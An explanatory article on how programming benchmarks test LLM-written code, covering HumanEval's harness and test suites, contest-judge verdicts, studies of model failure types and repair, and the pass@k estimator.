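# How code written by language models is tested for correctness, and how task difficulty and training-data contamination distort the results

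## How a programming benchmark judges a model's code

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do a great deal of code generation, which means producing source code from a description in ordinary language. Researchers measure how well a model does this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Many of the tasks are small, self-contained puzzles like those in job interviews and programming contests. Software scores the model's program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. The program counts as correct if it gets every output right.

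A test case consists of an input and either the output that a correct program must produce or a condition the output must meet. The test cases for one task make up its test suite. The harness is the software that extracts the program from the model's answer, runs it on the suite and records a verdict.

### One puzzle, from statement to verdict

The usual starting point is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks that Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). In one task, the program receives a list of deposits and withdrawals for a bank account that starts at zero. It must return True if the balance ever drops below zero, and False otherwise.

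The model receives this as a half-written function. The top line fixes the function's name, `below_zero`, and specifies that it takes a list of whole numbers and returns True or False. Under it sits a docstring, the plain-English description that Python programmers put at the head of a function, with two worked examples: `[1, 2, 3]` gives False and `[1, 2, -4, 5]` gives True. The body is missing, and the model has to supply it. A good answer might look like this:

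```python
def below_zero(operations):
    total = 0
    for amount in operations:
        total += amount
        if total < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

Extracting the code from a model's output takes some care. The models of 2021 continued the text they were given and would go on to write unneeded functions, so Chen and colleagues cut the output off at the first new line beginning with `def`, `class`, `print` or a couple of other markers. Today's chat models surround the code with explanation, so a harness looks for a Markdown code block (text fenced off by triple backticks) and falls back on rules of thumb if it finds none. The pipeline in *EpiCaR* (2026), for instance, then searches for words such as `import`, `def` and `return`, and restores the function's opening line if it is missing.

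Small errors at this stage can affect a score more than the quality of the code does. When models deliver their code inside JSON, a format for structured data, the line breaks sometimes arrive with one escape character too many. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports near-zero pass rates unless the harness repairs them, even though the programs themselves may be correct. The prompt template matters just as much. MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, omits from its prompts the function names that its tests call. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) gave a small open model 128 attempts at each MBPP task, and at least one attempt passed on 12.45% of tasks. In a separate run with the names supplied, the figure was 79.38%. Most of that difference has nothing to do with programming ability, which is a good reason to be wary of comparing scores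 from different harnesses.

The harness then joins the code to the task's test code and runs the two together. The suite for `below_zero` has six test cases. These are called hidden tests because the model does not see them while it writes its answer, but anyone can download them with the rest of HumanEval. The right-hand column below comes from adding up the operations and is not part of the dataset.

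| Operations | Required answer | Lowest balance reached |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | False | 0 |
| `[1, 2, -3, 1, 2, -3]` | False | 0 |
| `[1, 2, -4, 5, 6]` | True | −1 |
| `[1, -1, 2, -2, 5, -5, 4, -4]` | False | 0 |
| `[1, -1, 2, -2, 5, -5, 4, -5]` | True | −1 |
| `[1, -2, 2, -2, 5, -5, 4, -4]` | True | −1 |

Each test is an assertion, a statement that raises an error if its condition is false. The program above passes all six. If the model had misread the puzzle and checked only the final balance, its program would fail on `[1, 2, -4, 5, 6]`. The account ends at 10, so the program would return False instead of True, and the failed assertion would stop the run. Even a program that passed five of the six tests would fail, because *HumanEval* counts an answer as correct only if every test passes. This rule applies both in OpenAI's original and in the Inspect Evals version, which comes from the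 UK government's AI evaluators.

All this happens in isolation because nobody has read the model's code, which may loop forever or delete files. The harness code that Hugging Face adapted from OpenAI's release starts a separate process in a temporary folder, switches off Python's functions for removing files and launching other programs, and kills the process if it overruns its time limit. According to its comments, this is not a real security barrier. For stronger protection, Chen and colleagues used a sandbox, an environment that keeps the program away from the host machine and the network. OpenAI's public harness, *human eval*, ships with the line that executes the code disabled, so that users have to find the warning before they can run anything.

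The test harness marks each answer as passed, timed out or failed. Contest sites divide failures more finely, into wrong output, compile errors, runtime errors and timeouts. Time limits vary between harnesses. *EpiCaR* allows three seconds on MBPP, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) allows ten on HumanEval. Testing is quick, at least for problems this small. A sample run in OpenAI's instructions tests 32,800 answers, 200 for each task, in about sixteen minutes.

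### Functions, whole programs and where the tasks come from

`below_zero` is a complete-the-function task. The other common format comes from programming contests, where the answer is a whole program that reads its input as text and prints its output as text. In this format, the bank puzzle might become "read a line of whole numbers and print True or False", and the harness would compare the printed text with the expected text. The program doesn't need a specific function name, but it has to parse the input and print the answer in exactly the right form. Most of the 5,000 test problems in APPS, a benchmark from 2021, use this format.

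Some benchmarks, such as HumanEval, consist of tasks that people wrote for the benchmark. Others take their tasks from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites that hold regular contests for human programmers. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems from contests on these three sites between May 2023 and August 2024. The LeetCode problems come with starter code, so they remain function tasks, while the AtCoder and Codeforces problems are read-and-print tasks. Contest problems are useful because thousands of contestants have already tried them, which tends to expose unclear wording, and because each has a contest date.

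The contest sites don't all publish complete tests. AtCoder does, but LeetCode keeps its tests private and Codeforces truncates long ones. To supply the missing tests, Jain and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, write small programs that generate random inputs and inputs designed to expose errors. They then checked those inputs against solutions known to be correct. They used fewer than 25 generated inputs per problem because they found that models' scores stabilize at about 20.

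A benchmark can test a program by submitting it to the contest site, as *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) did with LeetCode. But *InteractBench* (2026) notes that Codeforces forbids automated submissions, and instead relies on an offline harness, with a handful of manual submissions per task to check that the harness and Codeforces agree. Benchmarks therefore often judge solutions to contest problems with a reconstruction of the contest's judge, which uses a different set of tests.

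### Why benchmarks run the code

Running untrusted programs in a sandbox is a lot of trouble, so researchers used to compare the text of the model's program with a reference solution instead. They either checked for an exact match or computed a score such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

Many different programs do the same thing. A one-line answer to the bank puzzle, `return any(b < 0 for b in accumulate(operations))`, is correct (given the right import) but looks almost nothing like the loop above. Changing `total < 0` in the loop to `total == -1` leaves the text nearly identical, but the program no longer detects an account that falls straight from 0 to −5. A text-overlap score will therefore rank the incorrect loop above the correct one-line answer.

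Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens with real model output. They computed BLEU scores for answers from Codex, then OpenAI's code-writing model, and plotted right and wrong answers separately for four randomly chosen HumanEval tasks. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Four plots from one model is not much data, but more is hardly necessary, because a text-overlap score doesn't measure what a program does. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that human developers already judge code by tests, and that some teams write the tests before the program.

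A second language model can also judge the code by reading it, without running it. Many training pipelines do this, but Fetanat shows that it can fail badly. In one case, a model's output had somehow become damaged, so that two thirds of its answers were not valid Python, mostly because of a stray closing bracket. A much larger judge model still approved 60.56% of the invalid answers. With 128 attempts per task, the judge accepted at least one answer on 96.44% of the tasks, while the tests did so on 28.27%. This gap is overstated because the missing MBPP function names lower the test results. The judge's approval of invalid Python is harder to dismiss, since none of the 70,239 invalid answers in the study passed its tests.

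### Functional correctness, and what a test suite can establish

Programming benchmarks are meant to measure functional correctness, which means that a program does what the task asks on every allowed input. In practice, they measure whether the program passes every test in the suite. Chen and colleagues, like most people since, also use "functional correctness" to mean passing the tests, which is convenient but slightly misleading.

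The bank puzzle allows any list of whole numbers, of any length, but its suite contains only six lists, none with more than eight entries. The broken program, which tests for `total == -1`, passes all six, so HumanEval would record it as correct. It passes because the account's balance hits exactly −1 in every test where it falls below zero, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The same is true of the example in the docstring.

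Nobody is likely to write that particular bug, and a single extra test such as `[-5]` would catch it. But some other wrong program would still pass with that seventh test added, and so on, because a test suite checks only a few of the inputs the specification allows. Tests can also be wrong, and then correct programs fail. Together, these faults can noticeably change a benchmark's results. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited the reference solutions and tests in its benchmark of 185 Python tasks, then regraded the same model outputs. The verdict changed for 170 of 1,890 answers, or 9.0%. Average correctness barely moved, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

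### HumanEval and its successors

Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 HumanEval tasks by hand, each with a function template, a docstring, a reference solution and some tests. They did so because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten public repositories contained answers to Codeforces problems alone. The researchers claimed only that they had not copied the tasks automatically from anywhere, not that the tasks were guaranteed to be novel.

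The suites are small, averaging 7.7 tests per task. A function that picks the longest string from a list has three tests, and one that checks for prime numbers has thirteen, two of which check the same number, 11.

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval tasks with one attempt each, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model it descended from, solved none. HumanEval then became the standard benchmark. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), scores on its leaderboard ranged from 3.6% to 95.1%. Current models score so close to perfect that *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) leaves it out. Newer benchmarks differ mainly in having more tests per task (HumanEval+, an extension of the same 164 tasks, has about 764), harder problems from contests, or a publication date on every task. Most still give an all-or-nothing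 verdict on each task, as *PerfArena* (2026) points out.

### Training data and the training cutoff

A language model learns from training data, a huge collection of text and code, much of it from the public internet. OpenAI gathered the data for Codex in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no data went into its training.

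Developers publish cutoff dates in slightly different forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for that model, but they can be months apart. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to July 2025. A benchmark should use the later date, because a task published between the two could still be in the training data. When a developer gives no cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is a cautious choice. A model may have trained on any task published before its cutoff, along with the solutions, but it cannot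 have trained on one published afterwards, provided that the date is right and the task was new.

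## Wrong output, compile error, runtime error and timeout

Programming contest sites test submissions with a harness called an online judge, which labels each rejected program by how it failed. Researchers use these labels to study errors in model-written code.

### What a judge checks, and in what order

Most judges follow the same steps. According to Kattis' *How judging is done*, the help page of a contest site, the judge first compiles the program, translating the source code into a form the machine can run. If that fails, the verdict is compile error and no tests run. Otherwise the judge runs the program on the first test case and checks for a crash, excessive memory use or a run that exceeds the time limit. It checks the output only if the program finishes normally. If the output is right, the judge restarts the program on the next test case. It stops at the first fault and reports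 it.

| Verdict | What the judge observed | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | The code could not be turned into a runnable program | Anything about the program's behavior |
| Runtime error | The program crashed on a test case | Whether its answer would have been right |
| Timeout | The program was still running at the time limit | Whether it would ever have finished, or with what answer |
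| Wrong output | The program finished in time with an incorrect answer | Whether it would crash or run too long on later test cases |
| Accepted | The program passed every test case | How it behaves on inputs outside the suite |

Contest sites usually label wrong output "wrong answer" and a timeout "time limit exceeded". Many also have labels for programs that use too much memory or print too much.

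A program can get a runtime error without crashing. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, and any value other than zero indicates an error. DOMjudge, a widely used contest system, reports a runtime error for a program with a non-zero exit code even if all its output is correct.

A timeout verdict is equally coarse. Kattis applies the time limit to each test case separately, so under a two-second limit a program can take 1.94 seconds on one test and 1.74 on another, but it fails if a single test takes 2.04 seconds. The judge then stops the program, and the verdict doesn't distinguish an endless loop from a run that needed another tenth of a second.

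### One program, two verdicts

Because the judge stops early, the label can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose a model had answered the bank puzzle from HumanEval like this:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    total = operations[0]
    for amount in operations[1:]:
        total += amount
    return total < 0
```

This program has two bugs. It reads the first entry of the list without checking that there is one, and it compares only the final balance with zero. The first of HumanEval's six tests uses an empty list, so the program crashes and the verdict is a runtime error. If the same tests ran in reverse order, the program would pass three of them and then return False for `[1, 2, -4, 5, 6]`, which is wrong output. Kattis always runs its tests in the same order, so its verdict is repeatable, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

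Judges also have different rules for choosing among several failures. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, uses the stop-at-once rule (ICPC, *Judging Details*, 2024). According to DOMjudge's general manual, DOMjudge instead reports the failure with the highest priority, and administrators can change the priorities (DOMjudge, 2024). Researchers who build their own harness choose their own rule. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, recorded the worst failure across all tests, ranking compile errors first, then runtime errors, timeouts and wrong output. Under their rule, the bank program above gets a runtime error regardless of test order. Two studies may therefore report different shares of runtime errors only because they use different rules.

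### ChatGPT's failures on LeetCode in 2023

The largest early count is in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, by Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023). In March 2023 they collected the 2,033 free LeetCode problems that accepted both Java and Python. LeetCode rates 501 of these as easy, 1,064 as medium and 468 as hard. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, each problem's description and LeetCode's code template, and asked for one program in each language. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0, and kept the first answer.

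Of the 4,066 programs, 2,756 passed all of LeetCode's tests. Another 1,082 gave wrong output, 177 had compile or runtime errors, and 51 were too slow. Wrong output made up 83% of the 1,310 failures. The researchers sorted the programs for a random sample of 154 tasks by hand to identify the kinds of problem, then derived rules to classify the rest. They also counted faults of style that tests don't detect, such as unused variables, and found them in 1,243 of the programs that passed.

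The 177 compile and runtime errors comprise 90 in Python and 87 in Java. (The paper's text gives 80 and 97, but its tables add up to 90 and 87.) The most common fault was an illegal index, such as asking for the tenth entry of a list that has nine, which caused 45 of the Java errors and 25 of the Python ones. The most common fault in Python was a type mismatch, such as adding a number to a piece of text, with 27 cases against 6 in Java. Looking up a missing key in a dictionary, Python's table of labeled values, caused 13 errors in Python, and the equivalent lookup caused one in Java. Part of that difference arises because Java's standard tables return an empty value for a missing key, while a Python dictionary raises an error. Only four programs, all in Java, had a syntax error.

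Harder tasks mostly produced more failures of every kind, in roughly the same mix. Compile and runtime errors affected 7 of the 501 easy Python programs (1%), 37 of the medium ones (3%) and 46 of the 468 hard ones (10%). Wrong output also rose, from 9% on easy tasks to 49% on hard ones. Compile and runtime errors accounted for 13% of the failed Python programs on easy tasks, 11% on medium and 16% on hard.

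### Where the labels blur

Whether a misspelled variable name causes a compile error or a runtime error depends on the language. Java's compiler looks up every name before the program runs, so it rejects the program. Python looks up a name only when execution reaches it. If an otherwise correct solution to the bank puzzle said `return Ture` instead of `return True`, it would work on every account that is never overdrawn and crash on the first one that is. A test suite without an overdrawn account would accept it. ICPC warns Python users in its rules that only a syntax error counts as a compile error, while an undefined name is a runtime error and adds 20 minutes to the team's penalty time.

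LeetCode separates compile errors from runtime errors differently. In *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) submitted ChatGPT's solutions to 728 LeetCode problems in C, C++, Java, Python and JavaScript. They got no compile errors in Python or JavaScript, and they list three syntax errors among the runtime errors. In C, 22% of programs failed to compile.

People who analyze a failure may describe it differently from the judge. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues open their paper with LeetCode problem 1093, in which the program must compute an average from a table of counts. They write that ChatGPT's program outputs 2 instead of 2.375 because it divides whole numbers and drops the remainder. But the judge's message, which they reprint, is a runtime error saying that it expected a list of numbers and received a single number. The program has both faults, and correcting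 the division alone would still leave it returning a single number.

#### Compile errors that come from the platform

LeetCode supplies a template with a fixed function name and wraps the submitted code in its own program, so valid code can still fail to compile. Of the 314 compile errors that Liu, Tang and colleagues classified, 29 arose because the model had written a `main` function, the starting point of a C or Java program, where LeetCode already had one. Another 12 came from a wrong method name, which in a few cases belonged to an older LeetCode problem, and three came from wrong parameter types. The code might have compiled outside LeetCode, but where the method name or parameter types were wrong, the model had also ignored the template.

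*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong, Yao and Neamtiu, 2024) submitted GPT-4o's C solutions for 202 problems to LeetCode. Of the 25 failures, four were compile errors, all caused by functions with the wrong number of parameters. The prompts had included the problem description but not LeetCode's function declaration, which the paper suggests adding. These four failures therefore reflect the prompt more than GPT-4o's command of C.

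An answer may also contain no solution. In the study by Liu, Tang and colleagues, 159 of the 314 compile errors occurred because ChatGPT returned the template with the function body still empty. Only six of the 314 were syntax errors in the usual sense. In Python and JavaScript, empty functions caused ten runtime errors instead. The compile-error rate alone would therefore greatly overstate how often ChatGPT made syntax errors.

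#### Silent faults that a checker makes visible

C doesn't check whether a program writes past the end of a block of memory, so a program that does may crash, print wrong output, or still print the right answer. LeetCode compiles C code with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory out of bounds. In the study by Chong and colleagues, 12 of GPT-4o's 25 failures were runtime errors, mostly of this kind. ICPC's published compiler settings for C include no such tool, so some of those programs might have received a different verdict there, and perhaps even been accepted.

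Integer overflow, where a number is too large for its type, causes similar confusion. It is common enough in contest programs that *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) lists it as a cause of errors. In C, a sum that overflows often wraps around to a negative number and the program keeps running, which normally leads to wrong output. However, LeetCode reported four such overflows in GPT-4o's programs as runtime errors.

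#### Formatting and communication

A program can compute the right answer and print it in the wrong form. Yandex's contest site has a separate verdict for this, "presentation error", which also covers missing and extra output. DOMjudge has no such category. It has some tolerance for extra spaces but otherwise treats a badly formatted answer as wrong output.

Interactive tasks, where the program and the judge exchange messages, add further ways to fail. A program has to flush its output, which means sending text out immediately instead of letting it collect in memory. If it doesn't, the program and the judge wait for each other, and ICPC's judge eventually reports a timeout even though slow code isn't the cause. *InteractBench* therefore has separate labels for this deadlock, for messages in the wrong format and for programs that send the judge too many queries. It also reports that on a task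 that required flushing, Qwen3-32B wrote code to flush the input as well. C++ has no command for that, so the program failed to compile.

### Verdicts for the models of 2025 and 2026

Wrong output is still the most common failure, at least in languages that models know well. Jha and Jha gave 315 Codeforces problems to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and asked each model for a plan and a proof, followed by a Python program. GPT-4o failed on 199 problems and Claude on 115.

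| Verdict | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 183 | 80 |
| Compile error | 6 | 31 |
| Runtime error | 10 | 3 |
| Timeout | 0 | 1 |

Claude made 31 compile errors, which seems like a lot for a much newer model. It made only nine when Jha and Jha asked for code alone. They capped answers at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), and Claude often used more than 1,000 of them on its proof, so some answers broke off before the program was complete. They blame both the cap and less disciplined formatting. These errors have little to do with the algorithms, and without them, 80 of Claude's 84 failures are wrong output. The ranking rule also lowers the count of wrong outputs, because a program that crashes on one test and gives a wrong answer on another counts as a crash.

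The near absence of timeouts is a less reliable result because Jha and Jha used at most three public test cases per problem. Public examples tend to be small, and even a slow program can finish quickly on a small input.

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) used better tests for this purpose, the complete official suites for 83 problems from ICPC regional contests and a university course. The study tested C++ programs from 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Wrong output was again the main verdict for nearly every model, but timeouts were disproportionately common for some of the stronger ones, most clearly the Claude models. The researchers explain that these models often find a plausible method but miss the optimization that would make it fast enough. That fits the way contests work, because a slow program is recorded as a timeout only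 if it gets through the earlier tests without a wrong answer.

Timeouts remain a small share of all attempts even for newer models. *VeriContest* (2026) counted 42 for Claude Opus 4.7 (4.2%) and 24 for GPT-5.5 (2.4%) on 1,006 problems that asked for code to match a formal specification. In one of its harder tasks, models had to write the specification, the code and a proof that the code is correct, using Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Syntax errors were the largest category of failure on that task for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. Very little public code uses Verus. Models probably make few syntax errors in Python and Java largely because they have trained on so much code in those languages.

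### What lies behind wrong output

When most failures are labelled "wrong output", the label explains little, because the cause can be anything from one misplaced symbol to a mistaken approach. Liu, Tang and colleagues sorted 157 of ChatGPT's wrong-output programs by the repair each one needed. In 62, the algorithm did not suit the problem, so the program needed rewriting. Another 51 needed changes to more than five lines in several places. Eight needed only a different operator, such as `<` in place of `<=`, or a similar small change. Such judgments are partly subjective, and the two graduate students who did the sorting initially agreed on 115 of the 157 programs.

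In one of the milder cases, the task was to sort boxes into "Bulky", "Heavy", "Both" or "Neither". ChatGPT's program stored the category as a single word and later checked whether that word was equal to both "Bulky" and "Heavy". No word can equal both, so the program never output "Both". The idea was sound and a programmer could fix the mistake in a minute, but the verdict is the same as for a program that solves a different problem.

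The number of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it came to being correct. On LeetCode problems published after 2021, ChatGPT's wrong-output programs passed 25% of their tests on average and its timed-out programs 51%. LeetCode stops at the first failure, so Liu, Tang and colleagues treat such figures as lower bounds. If testing stops at the first failure, the two-bug bank program passes none of its six tests in HumanEval's order and three in reverse order. It passes four if the harness runs them all. Running every test removes the effect of order, but a small mistake can still make a program fail every test, and a program that always returns False passes half of HumanEval's tests for this puzzle.

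#### Four patterns of failure

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) examines coding tasks that every tested model failed, to find out why. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark about using software libraries. All six models failed the same 114 tasks. The researchers read those programs alongside the tests they had failed and found four patterns of failure, with some tasks showing more than one.

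| Pattern | What goes wrong | LiveCodeBench (35 tasks) | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem mapping | The program solves a familiar problem that resembles the given one | 20 | 24 |
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | The approach is right but a step is wrong or missing | 31 | 35 |
| Edge case mishandling | The program fails on unusual inputs | 1 | 27 |
| Formatting mistakes | The answer is right but has the wrong form | 10 | 32 |

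The clearest example of wrong problem mapping is a HumanEval task about square brackets. The program must decide whether a string contains a valid sequence of brackets with at least one pair nested inside another. All six models treated this as the textbook bracket-balancing exercise, and their programs returned True as soon as they found some local nesting. A formatting mistake occurred in a LiveCodeBench task, where the expected answer was `"23"` with quotation marks and the models printed the digits without them.

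Edge cases explain only one of the 35 shared failures on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, although programmers often suspect unusual inputs first when a test fails. This is partly because the sample includes only tasks that all six models failed. The central problem in such a task is likely to be hard, whereas a mistake on an empty list may affect only some models. The four patterns therefore describe the hardest tasks and may not hold for an average failure. For BigCodeBench-Hard, the researchers also attribute many failures to vague instructions combined with overly specific tests.

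#### Separating the idea from the code

Reading programs by hand takes time and leaves room for disagreement. Hadhoud and colleagues used a more direct way to tell a bad plan from bad coding. Before asking models for code, they gave them the contest organizers' editorials, which briefly explain how to solve each problem. Since the models then had a correct method, any remaining failure should be one of implementation.

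With editorials, the average share of problems solved by the 19 models rose from 23.2% to 37.7%, and GPT-5's share rose from 67.5% to 83.1%. The models were evidently missing ideas that the editorials supplied, but on average they still failed on more than three in five problems with the solution explained. When the models wrote their own editorials first, the average was 23.1%, almost the same as without editorials. Editorials written for human contestants leave out details that an experienced programmer can fill in, so some of the remaining failures may involve reasoning as well as coding. Even so, the experiment separates difficulty in finding a solution from difficulty in coding it, both of which usually show up as wrong output.

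### Using verdicts to repair programs

Verdicts are most useful to someone who intends to fix the program. A compile error comes with a line number and a reason, and a runtime error usually identifies the operation that failed. A wrong-output message may include the input, the program's output and the expected output, but it doesn't identify the faulty line. A timeout message often contains only the fact that the program exceeded the time limit.

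Liu, Tang and colleagues tested how much error messages helped ChatGPT repair its code. They returned failed programs to it with LeetCode's error message, for up to five rounds. They left out the empty functions, since repairing those would mean starting over.

| First verdict | Programs | Accepted within five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Compile error | about 155 | 40 (26%) |
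| Runtime error | 184 | 52 (28%) |
| Timeout | 140 | 44 (31%) |

ChatGPT removed the reported error much more often than it produced a correct program. It fixed the crash in 143 of the 184 programs with runtime errors, but LeetCode accepted only 52 of those 143. The other 91 gave wrong output or timed out. ChatGPT also removed the compile errors from 115 programs, but 75 of these then failed in another way. These success rates are for GPT-3.5 and don't show what a current model could do. But when any judge reports only one failure at a time, the first failure can keep a second bug from showing up.

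More detailed feedback did not always help. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues compared the judge's messages and reports from code-checking tools with a bare statement that the program had quality issues. In a single round, detailed feedback worked better for style faults, where the tools identified the line and often the fix, but the bare statement worked better for crashes, wrong output and slow programs. The researchers suspect that vague error messages distracted the model. Over several rounds on 402 problems from 2022, detailed feedback produced better overall code quality, and pass rates stopped improving after about two rounds.

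Slow programs were hard to fix for a different reason: speeding one up often means choosing a new algorithm. Of the 96 timeouts that ChatGPT failed to repair in the five-round experiment, 24 still timed out at the end and 8 had become runtime errors. The remaining 64 finished in time but gave wrong output. Some of these had been wrong from the start, including a JavaScript program that looped endlessly because of a faulty condition. Others had started with a correct but slow method, which ChatGPT replaced with a faster one that didn't work.

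## Turning test results into a score: pass@k

A pass or fail result applies to one program, but a model given the same task twice will often write two different programs. Benchmarks therefore score models with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from a model for a task passes all the task's tests, averaged over tasks.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to have the model write k programs for each task and count the tasks on which at least one passes. This gives the right answer on average, but the result can vary a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues get a steadier estimate by generating more programs than they need, 200 per task for values of k up to 100. If n is the number of programs and c the number that pass, their estimate for each task is

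pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Since n−c programs failed, C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all failed. C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) is therefore the share of selections with no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all tasks.

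Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. If fewer than five programs had failed, every selection would include a success and the estimate would be 1.

When three of ten programs pass, the estimator calculates the chance that five programs drawn without replacement all fail as 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.917. A simpler formula treats 0.3 as the success rate of every attempt and gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832. This is lower because the formula in effect draws with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice. It uses 7/10 for every draw, which raises the chance of five failures to 0.168.

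The estimator is better because it is correct on average, while the shortcut is too low. If the model's true success rate were exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, which is the shortcut's answer. But the true rate is unknown, and another batch of ten programs might include one success or five. The shortcut underestimates pass@5 on batches with few successes by more than it overestimates it on batches with many. For a true rate of 0.3, the shortcut averages only 0.760 over many batches of ten, while the estimator averages 0.832. The estimator is correct on average because any five of the ten programs are a fair trial of five attempts, and the formula averages over all 252 such trials. Chen and colleagues prove the general result and find that the shortcut is still too low even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a lab using the shortcut could raise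 its score just by sampling more programs.

The formula works only if n is the number of programs. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn against using the number of tests instead. A single program that passes four of its ten tests would then get a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five would get 1, although both programs are wrong. Their main evidence comes from simulated coding agents, so it shows how bad the mistake would be but not how common it is.

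### What k means in use

For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass, which estimates the chance that a single request produces a passing program. A larger k applies to a user who can try k programs and recognize one that works. Codex's HumanEval score rose from 28.8% at k = 1 to 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100, but to achieve the last figure a user would need what Chen and colleagues call an oracle that knows the tests.

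Much of the gain disappears without the oracle. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of tasks with one program per task, and 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose the best of 100. When they instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

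Contest problems offer a better way to choose among programs, because their descriptions include worked examples. On the introductory problems in APPS, 4.1% of Codex's programs were correct on average. Chen and colleagues then generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed three worked examples. Picking one of these raised the score to 22.8%, slightly above the unfiltered pass@100 of 20.2%. A high pass@k is therefore more useful when programs can be checked quickly in this way.

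Two models can have the same pass@1 but behave very differently. Another paper called *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which model A succeeds half the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Probability that all five programs pass | 0.03 | 0.50 |

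A is better for someone who can test five programs and keep a good one, while B is better for someone who needs the same task to work every time. The measure in the last row is sometimes called Pass-hat@k, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) estimates it as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-program selections in which every program passes. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which at least a fraction τ of the programs pass. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers A's score from 1 to 0 and leaves B's at 0.5.

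Model B also shows why averaging over tasks has to come last. Applying the shortcut to B's overall success rate of 0.5 gives a pass@5 of 0.97, nearly double the true value. Although the shortcut underestimates pass@k within a single task, it can greatly overestimate it when applied to a whole benchmark at once.

### Temperature and single runs

The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to work. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token and, in principle, writes the same program every time, so pass@100 would equal pass@1.

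Many studies run a model once at temperature 0, as Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues did with ChatGPT on LeetCode. The result looks like pass@1, but it can differ from the average over many sampled programs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one. Sampled answers will be right 67% of the time on average. Always taking the likelier answer will be right 75% of the time, because the model then gets every question right where its chance was above one half. Both figures are legitimate, but they describe the model at different settings. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

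### All or nothing, or the share of tests passed

The formula counts a program as a success only if it passes every test. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) reports this as "strict accuracy", alongside a more lenient "test case average", which is the share of tests each program passes, averaged over all tasks. GPT-Neo, a small open model, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. On competition problems, it passed 6.5% of the tests but solved none of the problems.

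The lenient score was meant to show progress in models that solved almost no problems, and the paper said researchers might drop it once models improved. Chen and colleagues left it out of their APPS results later that year.

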